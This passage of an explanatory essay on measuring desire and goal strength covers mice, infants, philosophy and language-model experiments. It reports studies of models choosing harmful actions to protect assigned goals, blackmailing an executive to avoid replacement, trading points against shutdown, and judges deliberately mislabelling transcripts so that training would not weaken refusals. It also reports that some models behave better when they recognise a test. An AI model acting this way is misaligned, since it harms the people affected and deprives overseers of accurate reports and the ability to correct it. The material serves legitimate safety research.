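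The ranking also depends on what the experimenter offers. None of the seven compartments had a running wheel, and in two later studies mink spent more time in a wheel than in open water. The European Food Safety Authority also warns in its review that mink may care about space even though they worked little to reach the empty compartment, because the compartment was small and gave them little reason to explore it.

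### Paying for nothing

An animal may choose an outcome that takes more work than an available alternative. Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, measured this in a group of mice that could enter a test cage one at a time. In one corner, a mouse could open a door to a drink by poking a sensor with its nose, once on the first day and one more time each day after that. In another corner, a different drink always required one nosepoke. Each completed set of nosepokes gave a mouse ten seconds of drinking, so the mice couldn't make up for a higher requirement with longer visits.

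| Drink with the rising price | Drink that always cost one nosepoke | Days the test lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Bitter quinine solution | 64 |
| Apple juice | Water | 24 |
| Water | Sour solution | 24 |
| Almond milk | Water | 20 |
| Stronger sugar solution | Water | 15 |
| Weaker sugar solution | Water | 10 |
| Water | Salty solution | 9 |
| Water | Water | 9 |

A mouse dropped out if it failed to meet the requirement two days in a row. The experimenters stopped the quinine test after 64 days, when ten of the twelve mice were still meeting the requirement, so 64 days is only a lower limit on how long those ten would have continued.

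The last row is the control, in which water was available for one nosepoke in the other corner. The test still took nine days to finish, so at least one mouse was making several nosepokes for the same water. It may have been exploring, following a routine or unaware that the other corner required only one. The nine days for avoiding the salty solution are therefore no evidence that the mice disliked salt, even though they made several times the minimum number of nosepokes. A demand experiment needs this comparison for the same reason that the experiment with the key needed a condition with neither key nor door.

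The tests also show that effort can measure avoidance. In the first test, the mice worked for water mainly to escape the quinine, and they would work far harder for that than for apple juice. But the length of a test is a rough measure because it depends on the most persistent mouse, and only seven mice remained for the last two tests.

### Goal or habit

A mouse that keeps working for an outcome may be doing so out of habit. Outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed in the early 1980s, tests for this by making the outcome less valuable and checking whether the animal works less for it.

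*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a typical version of the test. Mice learn to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before the test on one day, they can drink that flavour freely for 45 minutes, and on another day they get a different flavour instead. Pressing the lever delivers nothing during either test. The second flavour controls for fullness, since the mice have had a drink on both days. Withholding the reward matters because a mouse that tasted the unwanted drink after each press could learn during the test to stop. A mouse that presses less from the start must be using what it already knows about what pressing produces.

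The difference between the two days gives a graded result. One simple index divides the difference by the total:

Devaluation index = (presses when valued − presses when devalued) / (presses when valued + presses when devalued)

A mouse that presses 20 times on an ordinary day and 5 times after drinking its fill has an index of 15/25 = 0.6. An index of 1 means the mouse stops pressing completely, and 0 means the value of the drink makes no difference.

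Adams found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training, and later studies replicated this, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. The training procedure also matters. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports on 13 rats in a procedure where each trial began when a lever slid into the cage. After one session the rats pressed less for a devalued reward, but with further training they rapidly became insensitive to devaluation. The lever's appearance may have become a cue that was enough to start them pressing.

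In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, by contrast, 44 rats pressed for alcohol in 50 sessions and then at least 50 more. At both stages, they pressed less in a test after free alcohol than after free sugar solution, and this difference did not change significantly with the extra training. When water replaced the sugar solution, the average reduction was about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the reductions among the rats (from a t value of 11.1), a very large effect. However, some rats became more sensitive to devaluation over time and others less so.

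A devaluation index doesn't measure how strongly a goal drives behaviour. A mouse that mildly likes a drink may stop pressing altogether when it has had enough, and score 1, while one that would press a thousand times for the drink may score 0.6 because it keeps pressing out of habit. A low score can also mean that the devaluation failed, for instance because the mouse still wanted more after 45 minutes of drinking. Habit can have the opposite effect when the test is how many presses a mouse will make for a drink, making the goal look stronger than it is. A mouse that has needed the same number of presses every day for a week may keep making them out of habit. An experimenter can find out how much of that effort is for the drink by devaluing it while the number of presses required is high.

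### What infants learn from effort

People use effort as evidence of value from a very early age. Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an animated character that reached two targets equally often but was willing to work harder for one of them. Depending on the experiment, it would jump a higher wall, cross a wider gap or climb a steeper slope to reach that target.

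The infants then saw the character choose between the two targets with nothing in the way. They looked longer, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise, when it chose the target it had made less effort to reach. The infants couldn't have based their expectation on how often the character reached each target, because it had reached both equally often. They also couldn't have relied on a single visual feature such as height, since the result was the same for walls, gaps and slopes. Liu and colleagues explain the result with a model in which infants assume that an agent weighs the reward of reaching a target against the effort required, and infer the reward from the effort it accepts.

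## Trade-off experiments on language models

Experiments on language models measure choices rather than physical effort. An experimenter can make a model choose between two outcomes thousands of times, and it won't get full, get tired or remember earlier trials. If the model is openly available, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated choices. But most of the outcomes exist only as descriptions in a prompt, so the wording of the question and the form of the answer may affect the choice as much as the stakes do.

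### Goals against harms

Safety researchers often test whether a model will do something harmful to protect a goal they have assigned it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) treats this as a trade-off between the goal's importance and the harm's severity. Its experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is well behind the current generation.

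They wrote 14 goals, ranging from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. Their 18 harms ranged from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gave 252 conflicts, which they studied in three steps:

1. **Scale the goals.** They asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, for every pair, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to place all the goals on one scale of importance.
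2. **Scale the harms.** They did the same with the harms, asking which was more severe.
3. **Measure the conflicts.** They described each conflict in a few lines and asked the model to answer A or B, where one letter meant doing the harm and the other meant losing the goal.

A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The logit for the harmful answer minus the logit for the refusal is the logarithm of the odds of the harmful answer. Jaipersaud and Creager call this difference the margin, and averaged it over ten versions of each prompt that varied the wording and swapped the two options. They then tried to predict it from the two scales:

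Margin ≈ a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

The scales came from questions that never set a goal against a harm, so the formula could easily have failed. The table shows how well several versions of the formula predicted conflicts that were not used to fit them. R² is the share of the variance in the margins that the prediction accounts for.

| What the prediction uses | R² on new conflicts |
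|---|---|
| Importance of the goal | 0.234 |
| Severity of the harm | 0.302 |
| Both, added together | 0.558 |
| Both, plus an interaction between them | 0.592 |
| A separate effect for each goal and each harm | 0.810 |

The simple formula did almost as well on a goal or a harm left out of the fitting (0.544 and 0.557). The interaction adds little, so a more important goal raises the log odds of the harmful answer by roughly the same amount whatever the harm. The change in probability still depends on the starting probability, as in any logit model.

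The rise from 0.558 to 0.810 matters more for measuring weights. In the last row, each goal has its own effect, estimated from the conflicts themselves. Some goals evidently lead to more or less harm than their place on the importance scale implies. A model's answer about which loss would be worse therefore only partly predicts how much harm it will do to prevent that loss.

Jaipersaud and Creager also included two goals from well-known safety tests: keeping the model's harmlessness training and serving American interests. Both fell near the middle of the importance scale. The same model should therefore make more harmful choices in a test with a more important goal, and fewer in one with a trivial goal.

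### From an answer to an action

A model that picks the letter of a harmful option might not act on that choice. To check, Jaipersaud and Creager had the model choose a letter and then call one of two tools, which are commands that a program would carry out. In some runs they inserted the letter themselves, to see what the model did after a choice it would rarely make. It took the harmful action 98% of the time after an inserted harmful choice and 3% of the time after an inserted refusal.

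This shows that a choice already in the transcript strongly affects the next step. It is weaker evidence that the model's preferences carry over to action in general, because a model that only continued the transcript would behave the same way.

The results changed much more when the form of the test changed. Jaipersaud and Creager turned 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and asked for three kinds of response:

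| Response | Harmful | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 37.5% | 62.5% | not possible |
| A sentence describing the next action | 47.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| A tool call, from a list of five tools | 73.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

The goals, harms and scenarios are the same in every row. Someone who tested the model only with letters would conclude that it usually gives up the goal, while someone who tested it only with tool calls would conclude that it usually does the harm.

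Adding a fictional scenario lowered the margins by about 7.5 on average, whereas adding tools raised them. A drop of that size turns even odds into odds of about 1,900 to 1 against the harmful answer. The drop was similar for most conflicts, so their ranking stayed partly the same, with a correlation of 0.69. A short question can therefore give a rough idea of which conflicts are riskiest, but not of how often the model will do harm in any of them.

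In the last set of tests, the model worked through a simulated mailbox over several turns. Each version had 1,880 runs:

- When the prompt laid out the facts and stated that the harmful action was the only way to save the goal, the model took it in 45.3% of runs.
- When the facts were on view but the model had to work out which action would save the goal, the rate was 25.4%.
- When the model also had to find the facts by opening messages, the rate was 2.8%.

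Only 2.8% of those runs were harmful, but 84% ended with neither the harm nor a refusal. Among the remaining 16%, roughly one run in six was harmful. As with measures of goal-directedness that allow for ability, a low rate may mean that the model did not find out what was at stake, rather than that it was unwilling to act.

The 2.8% rate is also uncertain because a second language model classified the runs. One of the researchers checked 30 of them by hand and agreed with the model's classification on 25. With that many disagreements, the measured rate could be far from the true one.

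Other researchers have found similar gaps. According to Jaipersaud and Creager's review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues showed in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2026) that the values a model prioritises shift when the test moves from multiple choice to open-ended responses. The review also cites research showing that the probabilities of a model's first token did not match the answers it went on to write. An experimenter who wants to know how a model will behave as an agent should therefore test it as an agent, even though one-letter answers are much easier to collect and analyse.

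### One scale for many outcomes

If a model has stable weights, its choices in different trade-offs should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a pattern by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting what Jaipersaud and Creager describe as a Thurstonian utility model. In a model of this type, the utility of each outcome varies from choice to choice around an average μ, with a spread σ, and follows a bell curve. The probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is:

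P(i over j) = Φ[(μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)]

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1 and spreads of 0.6 and 0.8, the number in brackets is 1, so the language model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, this formula allows some outcomes to produce noisier choices than others.

A good fit would show that one scale summarises the model's choices on the questionnaire, but not that the outcomes influence what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. According to Jaipersaud and Creager, the study found that utilities inferred from forced choices do not act as incentives in realistic writing tasks. Similarly, a mouse might reliably choose blue cheese over yellow but work no harder for it.

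In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used investment choices to test the consistency of twelve language models, including open models and commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked the models to choose between assets that differed in expected return and risk, for example an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

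Buchanan and Foster prove that the rule by which a language model picks its next token is exactly a logit model. The logits take the place of the systematic utilities, and the choice noise is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. An experimenter with an open model therefore knows both the logits and the temperature. But these don't give the absolute weight of a goal, because Buchanan and Foster still have to assume that each logit is the utility multiplied by some unknown constant.

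The models did well on several standard tests of rational choice. They rejected assets that had both lower returns and higher risk, ranked the assets without contradictions, and responded smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk. All of them avoided risk, to a degree that differed between developers.

The models did worse when the presentation changed. Moving an asset to another position on the menu could change how much a model favoured it. Adding a third asset that was plainly worse could also change how much a model favoured an asset, although it should not affect the choice between the first two. The logit formula keeps the odds between two options constant only if their logits stay the same, and a longer menu is a different prompt, which can change every logit.

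Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's order of preference is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, and that this instability changes the choice only when the model is close to indifferent. That is reassuring for someone who wants a model to pick a sensible investment, but less so for someone measuring a trade-off rate, because the rate is measured at the indifference point, where small changes in presentation can reverse the choice.

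### Does demand fall as the price rises?

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrowed their tests from economists who use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. They took a published survey about water quality and asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax for five years. They also varied the improvement, the area it covered and the household's income, and collected 16,200 votes in September 2026.

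The most basic test is whether the demand curve slopes down, so that fewer votes are "yes" as the tax rises. For a household with an income of $75,000, the share of "yes" votes at the highest tax was:

| Model | "Yes" votes at $3,000 a year |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" in all 600 trials of the first round, regardless of the tax. Two other older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, also voted "yes" almost regardless of the tax when the improvement was in the household's own watershed, but their votes varied with the tax when it was in someone else's.

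Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the six models, also passed the other tests that Alexander and Kling could score. For example, a household should be willing to pay at least as much to clean up a whole region as to clean up only its own watershed within that region. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the regional cleanup less than the local one in five of eight comparisons, while the two newest models never did.

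A flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives cost no weight. Haiku and GPT-4o mini would have advised voting for a tax of $3,000, but when Alexander and Kling asked for the highest tax the household should accept, Haiku's typical answers ran from $575 to $1,650 and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. The models may have a general tendency to say "yes", which Alexander and Kling haven't ruled out because they didn't swap the order of the options. The open-ended answers were also unstable, rising by a factor of 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o when the model was allowed to reason first.

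Consistent answers may also be far from what people would choose. Sonnet 5's estimates were about four times as high as those of the original survey's respondents, and Terra's were about six times as high. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass every test by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. The survey also concerns somebody else's money, so it measures how a model thinks a household should trade income against clean water, which may have little to do with any goals the model has.

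Reusens and colleagues found a similar divide between larger and smaller models in their hotel experiment. They had to exclude four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, from their main results because these models often chose the first room whatever it offered, or made choices that implied a preference for higher prices. A logit model fitted to such choices still produces weights, so an experimenter needs to check that the language model responds sensibly to price before interpreting them.

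### Trading points against shutdown

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested outcomes that might matter to the model itself. They asked each model to choose 1, 2 or 3 in a game and told it that its goal was to get as many points as possible. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 gave the most points but also brought a penalty: less computing power, restricted abilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. A sixth version had no penalty, but choosing 2 gave the model free time.

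Mikaelson and colleagues described the strength of each penalty or reward on a scale from 0 to 10 and ran every version 50 times at each strength. A model that trades points against shutdown should choose 3 when the shutdown is mild and stop choosing it at some higher level. The researchers call that level the switch point, and it is an indifference point measured in units of severity.

Across 48 combinations of a model and an outcome, they found:

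- 23 in which the choices depended on the strength to a statistically significant degree
- 15 with a switch point inside the range they tested
- 5 with what they judged a coherent trade-off
- 26 with no detectable trade-off at all

Their paper reports these totals inconsistently. The abstract gives eight models and 5 coherent combinations (10.4%), while the introduction gives seven models and 8.3%, which would be 4 combinations. Eight models and six outcomes make 48 combinations, so the abstract is probably right.

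The low number is evidence against a single, stable set of preferences about such outcomes, but it may also reflect the experiment's design. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise points, so a model that always chooses 3 may be following it. A model that never chooses 3 may weigh the penalty heavily enough to avoid even the mildest version. Both models could weigh points against the penalty consistently, even though neither switches within the tested range. Avoiding the penalty also always means giving up exactly one point, because the next-best choice is 2. Varying the points as well as the penalty would show whether a model would accept shutdown for a hundred points but not for one.

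Mikaelson and colleagues included a strength of 0, at which the penalty doesn't happen, to detect models that react to a word such as "deletion" rather than to the outcome. They based the design on an experiment by Keeling and colleagues (2024), which used the words "pain" and "pleasure". Some models in that experiment treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely".

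Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid the penalties only to earn more points. A model that cares only about points has a reason to avoid shutdown if it expects more rounds, but it loses no points by being shut down in the last round. The researchers therefore compared a final round with a game of many rounds. The results didn't match what a model would do if it were simply planning ahead. The models were 2025 versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, so none of these results covers the current generation.

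### Values fitted to an agent's moves

Arghal and colleagues tested a trade-off through a model's actions by placing a useless key in a grid. When two routes were equally short, the one with the key required no extra steps, so the model's tendency to choose it shows at most a weak preference. When the door was missing, 97.2% of the model's moves were still optimal, compared with 98.7% when the key was necessary. The key had some influence on the model, but rarely led it to make a suboptimal move.

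An experimenter can also try to estimate how much the agent values each situation in such a grid. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt with the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions and used a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks only one move ahead.

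The values that Okcu and colleagues fitted to the model's moves predicted 45.2% of its moves in held-out situations. When they forced the model to move before reasoning, values fitted separately to those moves predicted only 29.2%. Guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time. The method recovered much more structure from the moves of a perfect planner, so its limitations don't fully explain the low figures.

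The simpler hypothesis that the agent is trying to reach the goal square appears to predict its behaviour better than values fitted to its own choices. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and asked for a move, it chose one of the best available moves 76.7% of the time. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier percentage, because a situation may have more than one best move. Still, the result suggests that the fitted values are a poor measure of what the agent is trying to achieve.

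Okcu and colleagues also used the model's fitted values to calculate how much value it lost by not choosing the best move, given its apparent belief about its location. This loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. In three cases, the model walked into a wall that it correctly reported when asked separately. Such mistakes look like choice noise to an observer who sees only the moves, and the experiment suggests that some of this noise comes from the model failing to act on information it can report.

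### Goal conflict and the threat of replacement

The best-known experiments that vary what is at stake for a model test whether it will resort to blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed models in a fictional company, where they read emails revealing that they were about to be replaced and that an executive was having an affair. A model could use the affair to stop the replacement. The researchers separately varied two possible motives: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans.

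A model driven only by its assigned goal should not resist being replaced by another model with the same goal. This repeats the test for instrumental goals, because the replacement guarantees the outcome that the model's survival was meant to bring about. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that models blackmailed the executive even when the replacement shared their goals, and takes this as a sign that they were reacting to a threat to themselves.

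That explanation goes further than the evidence. The model may not have believed that its successor would pursue the same goal. It may also have followed a familiar story in which someone who finds a compromising email uses it.

*Thought Branches* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that self-preservation was the main cause. The experimenters took four reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before acting, and removed certain kinds of sentence from that reasoning. They then let the model continue afresh and compared how often it went on to blackmail. Removing sentences about self-preservation, such as one declaring that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations, made almost no difference, with a relative entropy of about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed half the time and the unit is nats, 0.002 would mean a change of about three percentage points. Sentences about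 the leverage that the affair provided, and about plans for using it, seemed to matter more.

This shows that the statements about survival had little effect, but a goal can influence a decision without appearing in the text. Similarly, a mouse's squeaks may have no effect on where it runs, even when its hunger does.

Another experiment changed the assigned goal and kept the rest of the blackmail scenario. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B:

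| Goal in the system prompt | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 60 |
| Put results before ethics | 23 of 60 |
| Three other goals, combined | 19 of 180 |

The system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Including a goal there of putting results before ethics raised the rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. The other goals didn't raise it. The goal that worked is unusual because it tells the model how to weigh results against ethics rather than naming an outcome to bring about, so the experiment may have changed the trade-off rate directly. Placing the same goal in a tagged passage instead gave 14 of 60, hardly more than with no goal.

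An apparently strong drive to survive can also depend on how the experimenter describes the situation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two simulated agents were running out of energy, and either could attack the other to take its supply. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The four other models never attacked under either description. The published averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so the rates for GPT-4o are probably five in six and one in six. With so few trials, a gap at least that large would arise about 8% of the time even if the description had no effect.

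Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some supporting evidence but it has significant limitations. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

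The original blackmail results are also weak evidence about newer models. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour, but a model's blackmail rate on a famous test may be low partly because the model recognises the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested.

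### Changing what a label will do

One experiment in the 2026 follow-up changes a single outcome and keeps almost everything else fixed, though the follow-up doesn't separate goal conflict from replacement again. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts and asked them to judge only whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an instruction. It had refused for ethical reasons in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In some transcripts, the instruction was to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and in others it was to help with surveillance of citizens.

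The judges saw the same transcripts under three conditions. According to the prompt in the standard condition, transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used as negative examples in training, which would make future models less likely to refuse. In the reversed condition, transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way instead. The prompt in the third condition included no consequence. Each judge made 90 calls per condition.

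Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls in the standard condition, 27.8% with no stated consequence and 16.7% in the reversed condition. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls in the standard condition and 3.3% in the reversed condition. Changing one sentence about what the label would do therefore produced a response size of about 70 percentage points in each model.

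A judge might produce the same results by avoiding whichever label the prompt connects with negative examples, without caring about future models. But several judges wrote that an accurate label would teach later models to obey harmful instructions, which suggests they were responding to that consequence. Models from other developers also changed far less. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls in the standard condition and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, so the wording alone doesn't force the mistake. Transcripts in which the model refused something trivial would separate the two explanations more directly.

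The judges gave up accuracy to protect the refusals. Lynch and colleagues then added a third label that let a judge decline to answer, so that it could protect the refusals without giving up accuracy. The table shows how often three of the judges still gave the wrong label in the standard condition.

| Judge | No label for declining | With a label for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% |
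| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% |

Most of the wrong labels disappeared once there was an honest alternative, which suggests that accuracy also influenced the judges' choices. Yet the Claude judges never gave the correct label when they could decline, and some still gave a wrong one. A stricter definition of compliance had a similar effect on Mythos Preview. Its wrong labels fell to 6.7%, and in 75.6% of calls it returned no valid label, mostly because it refused to choose.

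Even here, the results depended on the output limit. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 50.0% of calls when its output was limited to 10,000 tokens, and in 74.4% when the limit was raised to 32,000. The rate was lower under the smaller limit because the model sometimes ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

The result also held when Lynch and colleagues asked models to conduct a whole simulated test of another model and then label that model's behaviour. In the standard condition, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 never did. In the reversed condition, none of the three gave a wrong label in their 30 runs.

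This experiment tested frontier models from the summer of 2026, and its comparisons within each model are among the clearest evidence that an outcome can change what a current model does. Its comparisons between developers are much weaker evidence, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and didn't search as hard for issues that might affect GPT or Gemini in the same way. The experiment also used only 18 transcripts. A judge saw each one five times per condition, and those 90 calls are less informative than 90 different cases would be.

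## Whether goals have weights at all

Fitting a logit model to a mouse's choices will usually produce a weight for cheese, whether or not anything in the mouse corresponds to it. Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of desires, or states of wanting an outcome. Most accept that some desires are stronger than others, but they disagree about what this strength is and whether a single number can describe it.

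### What makes a desire strong

Each theory of desire has its own account of strength, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). Four accounts matter most here:

- **Power to move action.** One desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it when it believes it can satisfy either desire but not both, other things being equal. This is the usual account, and it comes closest to the weight of a goal.
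- **Feeling.** The stronger desire is the one the agent feels more intensely, or the one whose satisfaction would bring more pleasure.
- **Value.** The stronger desire is for the outcome that seems better to the agent. In a related theory, it is for the outcome that the agent's brain treats as the larger reward, so that getting it has more effect on what the agent learns.
- **Attention.** The stronger desire is the one that more insistently brings its object to mind in a favourable light.

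A thirsty person's desire for water is strong on all four accounts, but *Dimensions of Desire Strength* (Burdman, 2025) collects cases in which a desire's strength differs between accounts. A psychiatrist who is attracted to a patient may feel that desire more intensely than her desire to behave properly, yet still behave properly. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon, but they may not want a cigarette any more than before. Some desires, such as wanting to cross the street to buy groceries, may not feel like anything.

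Judgements of value can differ from desires too. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt: parents care more about their own children than about other people's without believing that their own are more valuable. The reward theory allows for this, because a brain can treat something as a large reward whatever the person believes about its value. However, habits and simple conditioning also involve learning from rewards, and outcome devaluation experiments show that a habit need not depend on what the reward is worth. *On Strength of Desires*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses these points to argue against the theory.

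### Does the strongest desire always win?

What philosophers call the law of desire is the claim that agents always act on their strongest desire. This seems natural if strength is the power to move action, but the claim can easily become empty. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese instead of the heated pad, and an observer explains that it wanted the cheese more. The explanation adds nothing if the only evidence for it is that the mouse went to the cheese.

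*Dimensions of Desire* (2008), a blog post, objects to a version of the law that defines the strongest desire as the one that ends up moving the agent. Under that definition, nobody can tell what an agent wants most until it acts. If a trivial change in the situation would have led to a different choice, the agent's desires may not even have had stable strengths beforehand.

The philosopher Alfred Mele defended the idea of motivational strength in 1998. As Burdman reports it, Mele's account is roughly that a desire's strength is its causal power to produce an attempt to satisfy it. A desire can have this power without producing an attempt, much as a battery has a voltage before anyone connects it to a bulb. If lightning struck a man and left him permanently unable to attempt anything, there would still be a fact about which of his desires was stronger when it struck.

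This gives strength a meaning other than winning, but an experimenter still needs evidence of it besides the choice it is meant to explain. Other choices can provide some, because strengths fitted to some pairs of outcomes also predict choices between other pairs. With ten outcomes, a Bradley–Terry model has only nine adjustable numbers to account for 45 pairs, so its predictions could easily be wrong. The claim that the mouse wants cheese more than warmth would be empty only if the experimenter chose new strengths for every pair.

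An experimenter can also change a desire by known means. Feeding a mouse before the test should make cheese less attractive relative to warmth, nuts and everything else, by related amounts. Evidence can also come from other kinds of questions, as when Jaipersaud and Creager used separate scales of importance and severity to predict a language model's choices in conflicts.

None of this proves that agents always act on their strongest desire. *An Argument for the Law of Desire* (2019) defends this law for motivation to act immediately, but notes that it has proved hard to state in a form that avoids counterexamples. The philosopher Chandra Sripada, for example, challenges the law by arguing that willpower can block a desire while it is still the strongest.

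Sripada's evidence comes from exposure therapy. After a dozen sessions, a man with a severe fear of heights climbs down a fire escape in a harness. Patients often report distress above 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 during such sessions. Sripada infers from the man's history, the distress and how extreme the task is that his strongest desire throughout is to withdraw. Mele replies that the sessions have plainly changed the man, and that the effort of self-control may itself make him more motivated to climb than to withdraw. The distress scale measures how the man feels, not how strongly he is motivated to stop. If we could measure his motivation, a split of 51 to 49 in favour of climbing would make Mele right and the reverse would make Sripada right, but we can't work out the split from distress reports.

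If Sripada is right, a weight estimated from choices combines the strength of a desire with the agent's ability to restrain competing desires. The weight would still predict what the man does in similar circumstances, but it might fail when he cannot exert the same self-control.

### Many dimensions and no common scale

Burdman concludes that no single property makes a desire strong. He includes feeling, value and the power to move action, and adds two properties that become visible only over time. Persistence is how long a desire lasts and how well it survives things that might undermine it, as an athlete's wish to win survives years of strict training. Recurrence is how often a desire returns. Burdman argues that people with an addiction can typically resist any one craving, and that much of their difficulty comes from how often the cravings occur.

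On his view, none of these dimensions is the true one, although one may be more useful for a particular purpose. A measured weight is then a legitimate measure of one kind of strength, but we can't infer from it how long the desire will last or how intensely the agent feels it. A clinic that wants to predict relapse, for example, may need to know how often cravings return, which a single choice between a cigarette and £10 doesn't show.

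Baker argues for a stronger claim, using the example of a person who would be delighted to find her office clean but has no motivation to clean it, and who will go out in the rain for a coffee she would barely enjoy. She would be more pleased by the clean office but is more motivated to get the coffee. To work out which she wants more, we would have to add feeling and motivation together, and there seems to be no common scale on which to add them.

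Feelings are hard to compare even with each other. A runner may know that her pride in finishing a marathon is more intense than her mild enjoyment of a television programme. But Baker doubts that it makes sense to say someone is exactly as proud of one thing as she is pleased by another. He thinks there is often no fact about which of two similar desires is stronger.

This indeterminacy affects an overall ranking of desires more than it affects a trade-off rate. An experimenter could still find out how far the woman would walk for coffee and how much she would clean for a tidy office. These results would measure her motivation, but saying that they measure how much she wants each thing, all things considered, would be an extra step.

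### A strong desire that never reaches action

The attentional account separates strength from action completely. *On Strength of Desires* defines a desire's strength as its power to influence attention. A desire might dominate someone's thoughts but have no power to make them act, because a belief blocks it, the person represses it or the conditions for acting are absent.

Burdman gives the example of someone who badly wants a war to stop but firmly believes that nothing they do could affect it, so they feel no inclination to act. Thoughts of the war keep interrupting their day, and news about it catches their attention. An experimenter who studied only what this person gives up for peace would find a weight of zero.

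The case is less damaging to the usual account than it seems. In a common version of that account, wanting an outcome means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. The person might give up their savings if they believed this would end the war. An experimenter could test this by offering a donation that the person thinks would help. If the person acted, the desire would turn out to have had the power to drive action all along, with only the belief missing.

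Some desires cannot be tested this way. Burdman mentions a mathematician who wants a certain proposition to be true. No action could make it true, and asking what she would do if she believed otherwise means imagining someone with a very odd view of mathematics. Defenders of the theory can classify this as a wish rather than a desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Attention is also a difficult measure to use, because a loud noise attracts attention although nobody wants it, so the account has to specify which kind of attention counts. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon ties desire to noticing apparent reasons in favour of an outcome. According to the encyclopedia, this is too narrow, since a fan who wants her team to win also notices people talking about the match and chances to hear the score. For a goal that the agent can act on, it is best to treat attention and weight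 as separate measurements. For an outcome that the agent can't affect, a weight of zero doesn't show indifference. Similarly, if a cat sits equally close to both ends of a corridor, a mouse's choices of direction don't show how much it fears the cat.

### Two values instead of one

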